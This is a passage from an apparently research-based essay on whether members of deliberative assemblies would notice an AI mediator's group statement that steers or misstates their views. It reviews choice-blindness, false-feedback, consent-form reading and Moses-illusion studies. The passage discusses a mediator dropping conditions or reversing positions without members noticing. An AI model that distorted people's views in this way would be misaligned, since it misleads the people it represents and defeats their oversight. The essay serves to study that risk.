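These catch rates may not belong in the calculation. In *Commentary on ‘How Something Can Be Said About Telling More’* (2006), Moore and Haggard objected that hardly anyone cares deeply which of two strangers is prettier, so when the wrong face turns up, people find it easier to invent a reason for choosing it than to conclude that their own action went wrong. They asked for a test on moral questions, where they expected people to be harder to fool.

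The Lund group replied that people are used to judging faces and often have strong opinions about them. They also cited an experiment later published as Hall (2010), *Magic at the Marketplace*. Shoppers at a supermarket stall chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again after the researchers had secretly switched the contents. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. The moral survey was the test Moore and Haggard had asked for.

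The effect survived that test, but in a weaker form. People caught 13% of the swapped faces on the spot and 41% of the reversed moral opinions. The methods differed too much to attribute the whole difference to importance, but it is in the direction that the critics predicted. Someone may also care a great deal about a moral opinion but not about how they mark it on a clipboard in a park. Members of an assembly whose statement goes to a city council have more reason to be careful than any of these participants had, but paid volunteers in a test of an AI mediator may not.

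Moore and Haggard also suspected that some participants noticed the swap and were too polite to say so. Johansson and colleagues answered in 2006 that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested were utterly surprised to learn of the trick. They added that in the photograph experiment, 84% of the participants who had reported no swap said they would have noticed if someone had swapped the pictures. They thought it would be very odd for someone who had secretly noticed to say this. That answer is less convincing evidence than the surprise, because a person who had seen a swap and kept quiet could give it truthfully.

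For the moral survey, Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy. They told participants that there was no time limit, that the researchers had no political agenda, and that nobody's opinions would be judged. Everybody has ticked a wrong box before, so correcting an answer carried little embarrassment. The researchers add that people answering the final debriefing question are, if anything, tempted to claim they noticed a change when they didn't, because otherwise they must admit they argued against their own views. Earlier studies found that people who score high on compliance or on wanting to look good are no more prone to choice blindness than others.

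A recent study has revived the objection. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people choosing between photographs on a screen, because pupils widen with surprise. Sixty-four people took part in two experiments, with eight swaps each. Their pupils widened on the swapped trials whether or not they reported anything, and they also failed to report mismatches they had detected. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people mostly notice the swaps but hesitate to say so.

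That may be too strong. A widening pupil shows that something registered, but not necessarily that the person knew it was the wrong picture. Some comparisons also involved few people. In the first experiment, only 11 supplied data for swaps they had not reported. But Wu's results point partly the same way. Nine people who had objected to none of their four swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

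As long as the sign-off procedure stays the same, it makes little difference which side is right. Wu points out that AI training records only the choice, so a person who notices and says nothing produces the same record as one who never noticed. The same is true of a vote on a draft. If Grassi and colleagues are right, the weak step is speaking up rather than noticing, and the product of the four steps may be just as small. The remedy would differ, though, since people who already see the problem need an easier way to report it rather than a better way to find it. Embarrassment in front of an experimenter can't be the whole explanation, because Wu's participants sat alone at their computers and objected least of all, though some may have worried about their pay.

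Trust in the experimenter has a clearer effect. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues ran the face task on a computer with 77 students, who could press a button to say that they had chosen the other face. Midway through, most of them saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing the researcher fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher pressed the button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

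So much of choice blindness seems to be reasonable trust. People assume that a laboratory can keep track of a photograph, and they doubt themselves first. This doesn't make sign-off any safer, because conveners normally present themselves and their software as competent and neutral. Even among the students who had recent reason to be suspicious, more than half accepted the next swap.

### From falsified answers to group statements

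Johansson and colleagues conceded in 2005 that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been told to look for them. They wanted to study ordinary choices, in which people don't suspect that anything has been switched. Sign-off falls somewhere between the two situations. Its purpose is to let members check the text, which should make them more alert than a passer-by filling in a survey. But members are typically asked only how strongly they endorse the statement, and they can answer that without considering whether it drops or distorts something they wrote.

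The experiments also leave participants unable to check their original answers. The slip removes the original statement, and Wu's participants never saw their chosen response again. Only the false record remains, and in the moral survey it has the person's own handwriting beside it. But in the experiments by Bakker and colleagues, each member's opinion stayed on the screen above the draft. Choice blindness is therefore a better guide to procedures in which members see a draft days later without their original contributions, and better still to those in which software tells people what they think. A Habermolt user who glances at the opinion her agent wrote and moves on is in much the same position as the voters in Malmö and Lund.

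Most of these experiments replaced an answer with its opposite, while steering may only remove a condition. People who miss a reversal will not necessarily miss a smaller change in meaning, because a reversal can require very little change to the text. In the surveillance statement, it altered a single word in a sentence that the participant had already read, which is close to ideal for hiding it. A group statement is new to every member, so each has to read it afresh, and a member may well react when it plainly contradicts her, as the smoking draft showed.

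The least favourable difference is probably in what a member does after noticing a discrepancy. In both surveys, people who noticed a false answer nearly always blamed themselves, but this did no harm because they still corrected it. A group member who thinks the others outvoted her, however, will see no error to correct.

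## Why there may be no settled opinion for the text to betray

Both the hopeful and the sceptical view of sign-off assume that a member has an opinion before she sees the draft. The third view is that people often work out what they think only when someone asks, partly from what they believe they have said before. A member who has never thought about congestion charges might write that she would accept one if bus fares fell. On another day she might have thought first of the traffic outside her child's school and never mentioned fares.

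If opinions form like this, someone who accepts an altered answer without noticing the change then works out her view partly from that answer. Approving a group statement would likewise help to create the opinion it records.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) describe an extreme and a milder version of this idea in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. The extreme version implies that choosing creates the preference, sometimes from purely arbitrary influences. The milder version is that people partly work out their attitudes on the spot. The extreme version is hard to reconcile with a large study they cite, in which people's party affiliation stayed the same for almost four decades. But party loyalty is an old habit, while assemblies often discuss specific proposals that many members have never considered.

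### Altered answers a week later

Strandberg and colleagues ran two experiments on the Lund University campus, with 140 and 232 people in the final samples. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 proposals on health care, schools and the environment, such as moving control of schools from municipalities to the state. They marked each answer on a line from complete disagreement (0) to complete agreement (100).

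The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of these, chosen at random, across the midpoint, so the participant appeared to hold a fairly clear opposite view. Half the participants only read each proposal aloud and said whether and how far they agreed. The others also explained why. Participants in both groups could change an answer by pressing a button.

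A few minutes later, participants rated the same proposals on paper, mixed with new ones. They did so again about a week later, and the researchers revealed the trick only after that.

Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The table shows how often a later rating fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original rating.

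| Answer | Exp. 1, minutes later | Exp. 1, a week later | Exp. 2, minutes later | Exp. 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Never altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The top row may exaggerate the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less sure of, and those answers might have drifted more anyway. It is safer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones, because the answers to alter were chosen at random. Alteration moved ratings by 12 to 13 points within minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week. The average effect after a week is modest, but it followed just one brief look at a false record.

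Explaining an altered answer seemed to make the shift in people's ratings larger. In Strandberg and colleagues' pooled experiments, accepted alterations had moved ratings by about 10 points after a week when people only read the answers out, and by about 20 when they also gave reasons. This is the paper's best-known result, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that ratings shifted at all. People who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations (roughly 55% against 45%), so the accepted answers in the two groups may not be comparable. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points in each experiment, which could be chance. The length of the explanation made no difference, although some people talked for four minutes and others for little more than half a minute.

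When a convener asks members to explain why they support a draft, some may therefore notice a problem while looking for reasons. Those who don't may end up more attached to the text than if nobody had asked.

Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people combine their memory of their original opinion with the false version they have just seen. If they gave both equal weight, their new rating would fall halfway between the two, which is roughly where the ratings were a few minutes later. On this account, people did have an earlier opinion, and the false record partly shifted it.

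The unaltered answers also suggest that most participants had an opinion of some kind, since on average these answers barely moved. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* (Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report of the first experiment, gives the size of the movements regardless of direction. A typical unaltered answer was 7 or 8 points from the original within minutes and about 10 points from it after a week. Some of that is imprecision in marking a line. The rest fits the milder version of the third view, in which people have a rough position and settle the details when asked.

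### Self-perception and cognitive dissonance

Psychologists have two well-known explanations for why people's attitudes follow what they have said or done. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, such as "I oppose this" and "I have just argued for it". Leon Festinger proposed that people relieve this discomfort by changing whichever thought is easier to change, often the attitude. In a classic experiment published in 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either a small or a large sum to tell the next participant that a dull task had been enjoyable. Students who received the small sum later rated the task more favourably than those who received the large one. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that the large payment justified the lie, while the small one left students uncomfortable until they came to believe it.

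Daryl Bem thought the discomfort was unnecessary to the explanation. According to his self-perception theory, people whose internal cues are weak or ambiguous learn about their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, by watching what they do. An onlooker who sees someone praise a task for very little pay concludes that the person liked it, and the person praising it concludes the same.

In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) argues that self-perception explains choice blindness better than cognitive dissonance does. In hundreds of interviews, participants who accepted an altered answer did not mention any distress they needed to resolve. This is only an impression, since the experiments did not measure discomfort, but it makes sense because someone who takes the false answer for her own has no obvious conflict to be uncomfortable about.

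One participant quoted in the thesis had given 85% agreement to legalising the download of copyrighted material for personal use, and then saw a rating of 10%. He said that he downloaded things all the time, so it was perhaps strange of him to be against it. But when he thought of the income that people in the entertainment industry were losing, he decided that it felt wrong. He mostly sided with the 10% rating, despite his own habits, but ended by saying that he felt very split.

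*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) put the dissonance explanation to a much harder test, with 4,898 students recruited through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. One group was instructed to argue against their own views, in most cases by writing in favour of higher tuition fees at their university. A second group was told that writing the same kind of essay was entirely up to them, and agreed. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies the university might consider.

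Dissonance theory predicts that students who choose to argue against their own view will change their attitudes more than those given no choice, because they cannot blame the experimenter. The students given a choice did feel freer, but having a choice made no difference to their attitudes. On a scale from 1 to 9, average support for the policy was 2.60 among those given a choice, 2.66 among those given none, and 2.14 among those who wrote about something else. Arguing for the unpopular policy therefore made students slightly less hostile to it, by about half a point, and most were still firmly against it.

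Defenders of the theory objected that even the students who received an instruction felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies reported even stronger feelings of freedom in their low-choice groups, but researchers still read the results as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove the theory. But the earlier essay experiments they reviewed averaged only about 17 people per condition, and the one Vaidis and colleagues modeled theirs on had ten.

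This also weakens Bem's theory, which implies that choice should matter because an essay written under orders is poor evidence of what its writer thinks. Vaidis and colleagues raise a simpler possibility, self-persuasion, in which people who spend several minutes looking for good arguments find a few that convince them.

Self-persuasion could well account for the extra effect of explaining an altered answer, if that effect is real, but it can't easily account for the shift among people who read their altered answers aloud without arguing for them. Their only evidence was the belief that they had given that answer, which is the kind of evidence self-perception requires. The essay writers, by contrast, knew they had been assigned their position.

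### Altered memories of a film

Similar shifts occur on questions of fact. For *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) showed 54 people a four-minute film in which two men kidnap a woman from a bus stop. Participants then marked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as that the older man wore glasses. An experimenter altered three of each person's answers, using a sticker trick like the one in the voter survey, and participants then had to justify the altered answers aloud.

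Participants corrected 61% of the alterations. Everyone then answered a second questionnaire about the film. The researchers set aside the eight people who said at some point that they suspected tampering. When the others had accepted an alteration, 68% of their new answers moved in its direction, if only to "don't know". Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all.

This happened within minutes, so it doesn't show a lasting change in memory, and some participants may just have wanted to be consistent. Still, people can have a definite memory, accept a false record of it and then report the false version. An opinion that changes in the same way may have been just as definite, so adopting an altered opinion doesn't show that someone had none before.

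When participants corrected a false answer, only 17% of the corrected marks exactly matched their first mark, and 64% were closer to the false answer than the first mark had been. Similarly, in Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, the longer people spent on an altered answer before correcting it, the further their later rating moved towards it. The researchers noticed informally that some of these participants began to defend the false answer and then stopped. A member who objects to a draft may likewise end up slightly closer to it than she was at the start.

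Other participants made the false answer fit by reinterpreting the statement. One statement was that the older man "jumps into the car and drives away". One participant had disagreed with it, but his answer was changed to the middle of the scale. He explained that he had meant only that the man got in, not that he was driving. Group statements are easy to reinterpret in the same way. A member who wanted lower speed limits near schools can read "stricter enforcement near schools" as close enough to what she had in mind, and later remember it that way.

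### Whether the new view is the person's own

One objection is that an opinion produced by a trick is not really the person's own, even if it is sincerely held. Suppose a member comes to oppose a congestion charge because software told her that she had always opposed it. She may defend the position well and vote accordingly, but she holds it because of a lie about her past and would presumably feel wronged if she found out.

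Strandberg and colleagues do not think their results expose a flaw in people's attitudes. They see no reason why people should hold opinions firmly enough to notice every alteration, and they suspect that admiration for firm opinions feeds political polarisation. They argue that people respond reasonably to strange evidence when they believe they hold an opinion they appear to have just stated. They are even encouraged that such a brief intervention can lead people to find support for a position other than their own. Constructivists, as supporters of the third view are often called, could add that accidents shape every opinion, such as who one's parents were or which newspaper was on the table, so nobody would have opinions of their own if those had to be free of outside influence.

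That is a good defence of the participants but not of whoever altered their answers, since reasoning well from a false record doesn't excuse falsifying it. Some influences on an opinion are also more legitimate than others. If a member drops her opposition because another member shows that the charge would pay for more buses, she can learn exactly how her mind was changed and still agree. But if she drops it because of a false record, she loses her reason for agreeing when she finds out.

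One way to test this is to tell people about the alteration and see whether they keep the new opinion. Strandberg and colleagues told their participants only after the last rating, so their experiments can't show whether they would. An earlier experiment on photographs of faces, by Taya and colleagues, offers a hint. Swapping the photographs changed people's preferences at first but not a week later. Sivén and colleagues point out that those participants had learned of the trick before they chose again. The new preferences may have disappeared because people knew where they came from, or because a week had passed.

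The constructivists have a point about group statements, because deliberation is supposed to change people's minds. A member who takes from the draft a position she had never considered has not been wronged if the draft describes the group accurately. But a convener cannot use this to excuse a draft that misreports what the others wrote, because members who move towards it are responding to an agreement that didn't exist.

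### Later agreement with a group statement

None of these experiments asked people to approve a text written for a group, and the mechanism would have to work somewhat differently there. A member knows that she did not write the draft, so she is unlikely to mistake it for a record of her own opinion. But she did approve it, and if people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, she may later conclude from this that she broadly agrees with it. The effect could be stronger than in the experiments, because her approval was real whereas the experimenters invented the behaviour, or weaker, because she can tell herself that she was only being cooperative.

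Either way, a convener can't validate a statement by asking members afterwards whether they still agree with it. Suppose that the draft reversed a member's position and she approved it, and that she then behaves like the participants who accepted an altered answer. Suppose also that members who approved a faithful draft behave like participants whose answers nobody altered. If the two kinds of draft are equally likely to begin with, the ratings in the two experiments imply the following:

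| When the member still agrees | Chance that the draft was faithful |
|---|---|
| Minutes later | 55% to 56% |
| A week later | 64% to 68% |

So agreement at the end of the session would be almost useless as a check, and agreement a week later would be weak evidence. Even these figures overstate how well the check works for smaller errors, because they concern outright reversals. If the draft only dropped a condition, such as the lower bus fares, the member was never on the opposite side, so her view has little room to shift back. She would probably agree later about as often as if the draft had kept the condition.

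The same problem affects the Habermas Machine experiments, in which participants mostly picked the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. We would expect this result if the statement had captured a real convergence, but also if reading, rating and approving the statement had moved people towards it.

Checking whether a statement was faithful when written requires comparing it with what the members wrote before they saw it. Steering here means departing from what members contributed, whether or not they had settled opinions. For example, the record can show that a member wrote that bus fares would have to fall, even if she never had a settled opinion about the congestion charge. A strict constructivist could object that these early texts are no more authentic than anything later, since each member wrote hers in five minutes in answer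 to a question the convener had chosen. That would be a serious problem if the comparison were meant to show what people think deep down, but it is only meant to show whether the statement departs from what they wrote.

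## Whether people read what they agree to

Reading the draft is the first of the four steps to an objection, because members can't compare it with what they wrote unless they read it. Researchers have measured reading most thoroughly for terms of service, software licences and research consent forms. All of these differ from group statements, mostly in ways that give people less reason to read them.

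### An invented social network

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network, supposedly to evaluate it before its launch. The sign-up page let them accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The terms of service then appeared for everyone. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, but a few slow readers raised that figure, and half spent 14 seconds or less. Almost all the students (93%) accepted the terms, which allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and to take their first-born child as payment.

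The best-known result, that 98% of participants missed these clauses, is inferred from what they wrote when the researchers asked about their concerns. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, using terms that demanded a kidney instead of a child. Only four people mentioned the kidney, yet 83 rejected the terms. Some of the 83 may have seen the clause and thought it too silly to mention, so counting who mentioned it is a poor way to measure how many missed it. Still, 417 people accepted, and most of them can't have read far, since half of all participants spent less than 32 seconds on 4,741 words.

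In another part of the survey, the same people estimated they had spent 12 or 13 minutes on the terms for services such as Facebook, but they spent an average of 81 seconds on NameDrop's. A convener would therefore learn very little from a box that members tick to confirm they have read the statement.

### Software licences and the careful minority

The NameDrop participants knew they were in a study of some kind. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) instead used the browsing records of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence. An earlier version of the paper (2009), with 66 companies, reported that people who opened a licence kept it on screen for a median of 29 seconds, although the licences averaged 2,277 words.

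These shoppers had to follow a link to see the licence. Sign-off normally puts the text in front of members, which makes them more likely to look at it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of 64 people ticked a box to accept a privacy policy without following the link to it. Others who saw the same 451-word policy on the page itself looked at it for close to a minute.

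*Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall* (Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson, Collier and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of presenting consent information in a Swedish trial of a digital alcohol programme. Some people saw everything on one page, while others had to click for details of how the trial would handle their data. Two months later, those who had needed to click remembered somewhat less about data handling. If a convener puts members' original opinions behind a link, few members are likely to open them.

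Bakos and colleagues tested some economists' claim that most customers can safely ignore the fine print, because sellers will offer fair terms to avoid losing the minority who read it. This claim resembles the argument from many readers. In one well-known illustration, between a fifth and a third of buyers had to read the terms for this to work. Bakos and colleagues found that roughly a hundredth of that share did.

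A group statement needs far fewer careful readers than a software contract does, because one member who spots an error can describe it in her critique, and the mediator can then correct it for everyone. A software company loses little if one customer in 1,000 leaves. If each of five members had a 20% chance of reading carefully, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 67%. If only two of the five were in a position to object, the chance that at least one of those two read carefully would be 36%.

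### Hidden sentences and comprehension tests

Consent forms are a closer comparison, because some are as short as a group statement. In *Some researchers wear yellow pants, but even fewer participants read consent forms*, Douglas, McGorray and Ewell (2021) put a sentence about yellow pants into the consent forms for laboratory experiments and later tested whether people remembered the colour. Most participants in the first study had not read the form thoroughly. In the second, people remembered the colour more often when the sentence was in one of the first two sections, but even then fewer than 70% did. Recall also dropped when the researcher left the room while participants read, so members who approve a draft alone at home may read it less carefully.

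If members read group statements in the same way, they are more likely to see a distortion near the start than one further down. The speed-limit draft opened with its most obvious distortion, the claim that current limits are appropriate, and most members would probably read that far. Fewer would reach a softened demand in the fourth sentence. A missing condition is even harder to notice, because a member can be sure it is missing only if she has read the whole text or searched for it.

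Very short forms don't solve the problem. In *Is ‘Informed Consent’ an Oxymoron?*, Evans (2019) interviewed the communication researcher Evan Perrault, who had tested a 71-word form on 429 people online. About a third of them did not know how long the study would take, and 83% could not recall its risks. The 77% who could not name the lead researcher are weaker evidence about reading, since people forget names they have read. In an earlier study by Perrault, with forms of about 150 to 190 words, around 21% of people did not read the form at all and 69% skimmed it.

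That leaves about 10% who read a text of this length in full. If members treated drafts the same way, and could notice a missing condition only by reading the whole draft, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of two members with reason to object would notice it. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a member who cares about bus fares can scan a draft for them in seconds.

Other studies of consent forms give similar results:

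- *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* covers seven studies with 7,378 people. According to *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies*, between 6% and 8.9% could plausibly have read the form, and another 17.8% could have skimmed it.
- Cummings, Zagrodney and Day (2015), in *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate*, gave some people a form that mentioned sharing their data publicly and others a form that did not. About a third of those whose form lacked the passage said that they had seen it.

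People do much better when reading is the task. BlackDoctor's *Shorter Clinical Trial Consent Forms Improve Participant Comprehension* describes a recent trial in which participants read a consent form, then answered 28 questions without looking back. Those given the medium-length version scored highest, at 79.3%. Carr and Conry-Murray (2025), in *Uninformed Consent?*, tested 228 adults on two forms and found that interactive questions increased how much people said they had read. So most adults can understand such texts, and the low figures elsewhere mainly reflect low effort.

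### The shortest plausible reading time

A convener can check whether members had time to read a draft. If a text has $W$ words and a person reads $v$ words a minute, one reading takes this many seconds:

$$t = \frac{60W}{v}$$

*Assessment of Length and Readability of Informed Consent Documents* applies this method to the forms for four COVID-19 vaccine trials, using reading speeds of 175, 240 and 300 words a minute for slow, average and fast readers. The forms averaged 8,333 words, so an average reader would need about 35 minutes to read one.

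The terms of service in the first NameDrop experiment had 4,316 words, according to IBTimes UK. A fast reader would need 60 × 4,316 / 300 = 863 seconds, or more than 14 minutes. The median participant spent 14 seconds, which is enough for 70 words at that speed, or less than 2% of the text. The same calculation for other texts gives:

| Text | Words | One fast reading | Time observed | Share a fast reader could cover |
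|---|---|---|---|---|
| NameDrop terms, students | 4,316 | 14 min 23 s | 14 s (median) | 2% |
| NameDrop terms, over-50s | 4,741 | 15 min 48 s | 32 s (median) | 3% |
| Software licences, Bakos and colleagues | 2,277 | 7 min 35 s | 29 s (median) | 6% |
| Consent form, Cummings and colleagues | 481 | 1 min 36 s | 26 s (average of 38 people) | 27% |
| Privacy policy shown on the page, Steinfeld | 451 | 1 min 30 s | about 60 s | 67% |

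These shares can overstate how much people read, because the recorded times include time spent looking away from the screen. But someone who skims can pick out the topics of a text much faster than 300 words a minute. The method can therefore show that a person did not read every word, but it cannot show that she read carefully or that she learned nothing.

A 150-word group statement takes 30 seconds to read at the fast speed, 38 at the average and 51 at the slow. Even at the fast speed, a member who approves it after 10 seconds has had time to read only about a third of it. But at that speed, the 14 seconds that covered 2% of NameDrop's terms would cover nearly half of this statement, and the 29 seconds that shoppers spent on a licence would cover almost all of it. Equally impatient people would read a far larger share of a group statement, so the published rates suggest that members may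 approve a statement without reading all of it, but can't be used to estimate how many would.

Checking a statement takes longer than reading it, because a member also has to read her own opinion again. If that opinion is 65 words long, the average in the Habermas Machine experiments, she has to read 215 words in total, which takes 54 seconds at the average speed and 74 at the slow one. Participants in the experiments by Bakker and colleagues had roughly 60 seconds per draft. With texts of this length, an average reader would have about six seconds left to compare the two and give her ratings, and a slow reader would not finish reading. If members can see one another's opinions, comparing the statement with all five would mean reading 475 words. That would take about two minutes at the average speed, which is not long for a text that represents the whole group.

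### Whether the reasons for skipping apply to sign-off

People often say they don't read what they agree to because it is too long. Perrault and Keating (2017), in *Seeking Ways to Inform the Uninformed*, tested seven layouts of a consent form on 547 people and found no difference in reading or comprehension. When asked what would make them read the form, participants most often said a shorter one with the important parts highlighted.

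The evidence that shorter forms get more readers is mixed. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, 53.2% of people with the short form said they had read at least half of it, against 46.6% with the standard one, a difference that could be due to chance. Parfenova, Niftulaeva and Carr (2024) found that 1,283 people spent an average of 35.4 seconds on consent forms and did not spend more time on longer ones. If people spend about half a minute on a form whatever its length, they will read a larger share of a short one. At an average reading speed, 35.4 seconds is enough for about 142 words.

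Customers also have little reason to study terms that they can't change. Companies rewrite them unilaterally, and customers can only accept or leave. Marotta-Wurgler reports in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that even shoppers who read a licence were equally likely to buy whether or not it was one-sided. Sign-off gives members more power over the text, especially when they can critique a draft and the mediator revises it in response. They have less power in the final vote, when nobody will edit the text again and one vote out of five may not change the result. If power over the text motivates reading, members will probably read the first draft more closely than the final one, even though that is the version the convener publishes.

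Trust seems to matter too. In the 2009 data, visitors to the websites of freeware companies opened the licence in 0.14% of visits, compared with 0.05% for established retailers. Bakos and colleagues suggest that shoppers may rely on the reputation of larger companies. Nearly everyone skipped the licence in both cases, so mild suspicion does not lead many people to read. Members may well trust a university or a city council more than a software company, and a good first draft gives them a reason to trust the second draft.

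Online, people are asked to agree to terms so often that skipping some is almost unavoidable. *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky* (Ireland and Beelen, 2026) reports that the average terms of use on 50 large platforms grew from 2,086 words in 1999 to 10,562 in 2025, and that platforms revise them 1.42 times a year. Someone with accounts on ten such platforms who read every new version would face about 150,000 words a year, or more than ten hours of reading. A single group statement is much less to read, but the burden grows when an assembly asks its members to approve 30 recommendations on its last afternoon, or when members have to rate several similar drafts in a row.

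Many people skip a text because it stands between them and something they want. In a summary for Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) explains that participants in the first NameDrop study saw the policies as an unnecessary burden on the way to the service. People in a deliberation came to produce the statement, so this reason for skipping it should be weaker. The reason may return at the end of a long session, when approval is the last step before members can go home or collect their payment.

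People also report reading more when more is at stake. In two surveys described in *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials*, only 7.3% and 11.5% of patients said they had not read the written information at all. The NameDrop participants' estimates of their own reading times are a reason to doubt these numbers, but cancer patients presumably do read more than people joining a website. Members of an assembly on a local bus route probably fall between the two.

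Familiarity with the subject of a group statement could make members read it more closely or less closely. They have just written about the subject, and most people are curious to see what became of their opinion. The opinion-exclusion test suggests that at least some members do read, because members agreed less with drafts that left their opinions out, which they could hardly have done without reading them. But members may also skim because they think they already know what the text says. Relias Media's *Most Parents Decide on Study Participation Before Receiving Consent Form* reports a survey of 88 parents whom researchers had asked to enrol a child in a study. Two thirds had decided before they received the form, and of those who remembered getting it, only a quarter said it had taught them anything new. Skimming is harmless for a parent who has already heard an accurate explanation, but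 a member who has just spent an hour discussing bus fares may skim for the same reason and miss the one sentence in which the draft departs from what she wrote.

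## Whether readers notice that a meaning has changed

Members who read the whole draft may still miss a change in its meaning. Psychologists have studied this kind of oversight since 1981, mostly by putting a wrong word into a question. The best-known example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the Ark. In a semantic illusion like this one, a word makes the sentence false or absurd, but readers miss it because it fits the topic.

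### The Moses illusion

Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated the Moses illusion, warned participants that some questions might be impossible to answer. Participants still answered four such questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020). Ignorance can't explain this, because Erickson and Mattson counted only questions for which the participant knew the right name.

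Speckmann and Unkelbach found much the same with 200 Americans online. Each person answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and could always choose "This question can't be answered in this form". They gave the expected answer to 54% of the faulty questions. The researchers then asked who or what belonged in each question, for example which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark. Leaving out the questions where people couldn't say lowered the figure only to 52%.

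Asking people afterwards is imperfect because a faulty question can confuse them. In an experiment in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996), participants later answered questions such as who took the animals on the ark. They gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it in an earlier question, and about 3% of the time if they hadn't.

People miss a wrong word only when it resembles the right one. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Noah with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) tested smaller differences. Some people got questions with a close substitute, such as Moses, and others got the same questions with a more distant one, such as Goliath. With unlimited time and instructions to think as deeply as possible, people caught 30% of the close substitutes and 47% of the distant ones.

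### Why people read past the wrong word

Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested four explanations, which Kamas and colleagues summarise. One is that people notice the wrong name but politely answer the question the experimenter must have meant. If so, it should be easier to point out the error than to ignore it. Reder and Kusbit told participants either to flag faulty questions or to overlook small errors and answer the gist. Answering the gist was easier, with faster responses and fewer mistakes.

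People who miss a wrong word still seem to take it in. When participants read the questions one word at a time, they spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed it than when they caught it. People also don't seem to miss it because the right fact doesn't come to mind. Participants who studied the facts beforehand answered faster and knew more of the answers, but they caught no more of the errors.

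The remaining explanation was partial matching, in which people compare the question with what they remember and accept an approximate fit. The words "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" bring the story of Noah to mind. The reader then checks the rest of the question against the story and accepts any word that has enough in common with it. Readers accept Moses because he is another bearded old man from the Bible with a story about water. They reject Nixon, who has nothing in common with the story. Kamas and colleagues argue that memory has to work this way because questions about a fact rarely use the exact words in which a person learned it.

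Participants also noticed more of the wrong words after a question about something that distinguishes the wrong word from the right one. They missed 42% of the wrong words after an unrelated question, but 30% after a question such as "What sea did Moses part?" A question about something Moses and Noah share made no difference.

Partial matching would make a lost condition easy to miss. A member who would accept a congestion charge only if bus fares fell might see a draft that supports the charge "together with better buses". This sounds like her opinion, but her support is no longer conditional on lower fares.

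A second explanation concerns how people understand the sentence itself. Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue that people form an understanding that is "good enough" for what they need to do next, which in conversation is usually to give a suitable reply. This can lead them to miss errors. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people, "When an airplane crashes, where should the survivors be buried?" Readers don't need to remember a particular fact to see the problem, since survivors are alive by definition. But the crash and the burial suggest dead passengers, and a reader can answer without considering what "survivors" means. Barton and Sanford found that extra information made people worse at spotting the problem only if it was relevant to the answer. They concluded that people don't examine individual words closely when the context already gives them enough to answer.

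If members miss changes in meaning because they compare the draft only loosely with their memory of what they wrote, showing their original opinions beside it at sign-off should help. But if they only partly work out what the words mean, they can read both texts and still miss the difference.

### Passages read twice

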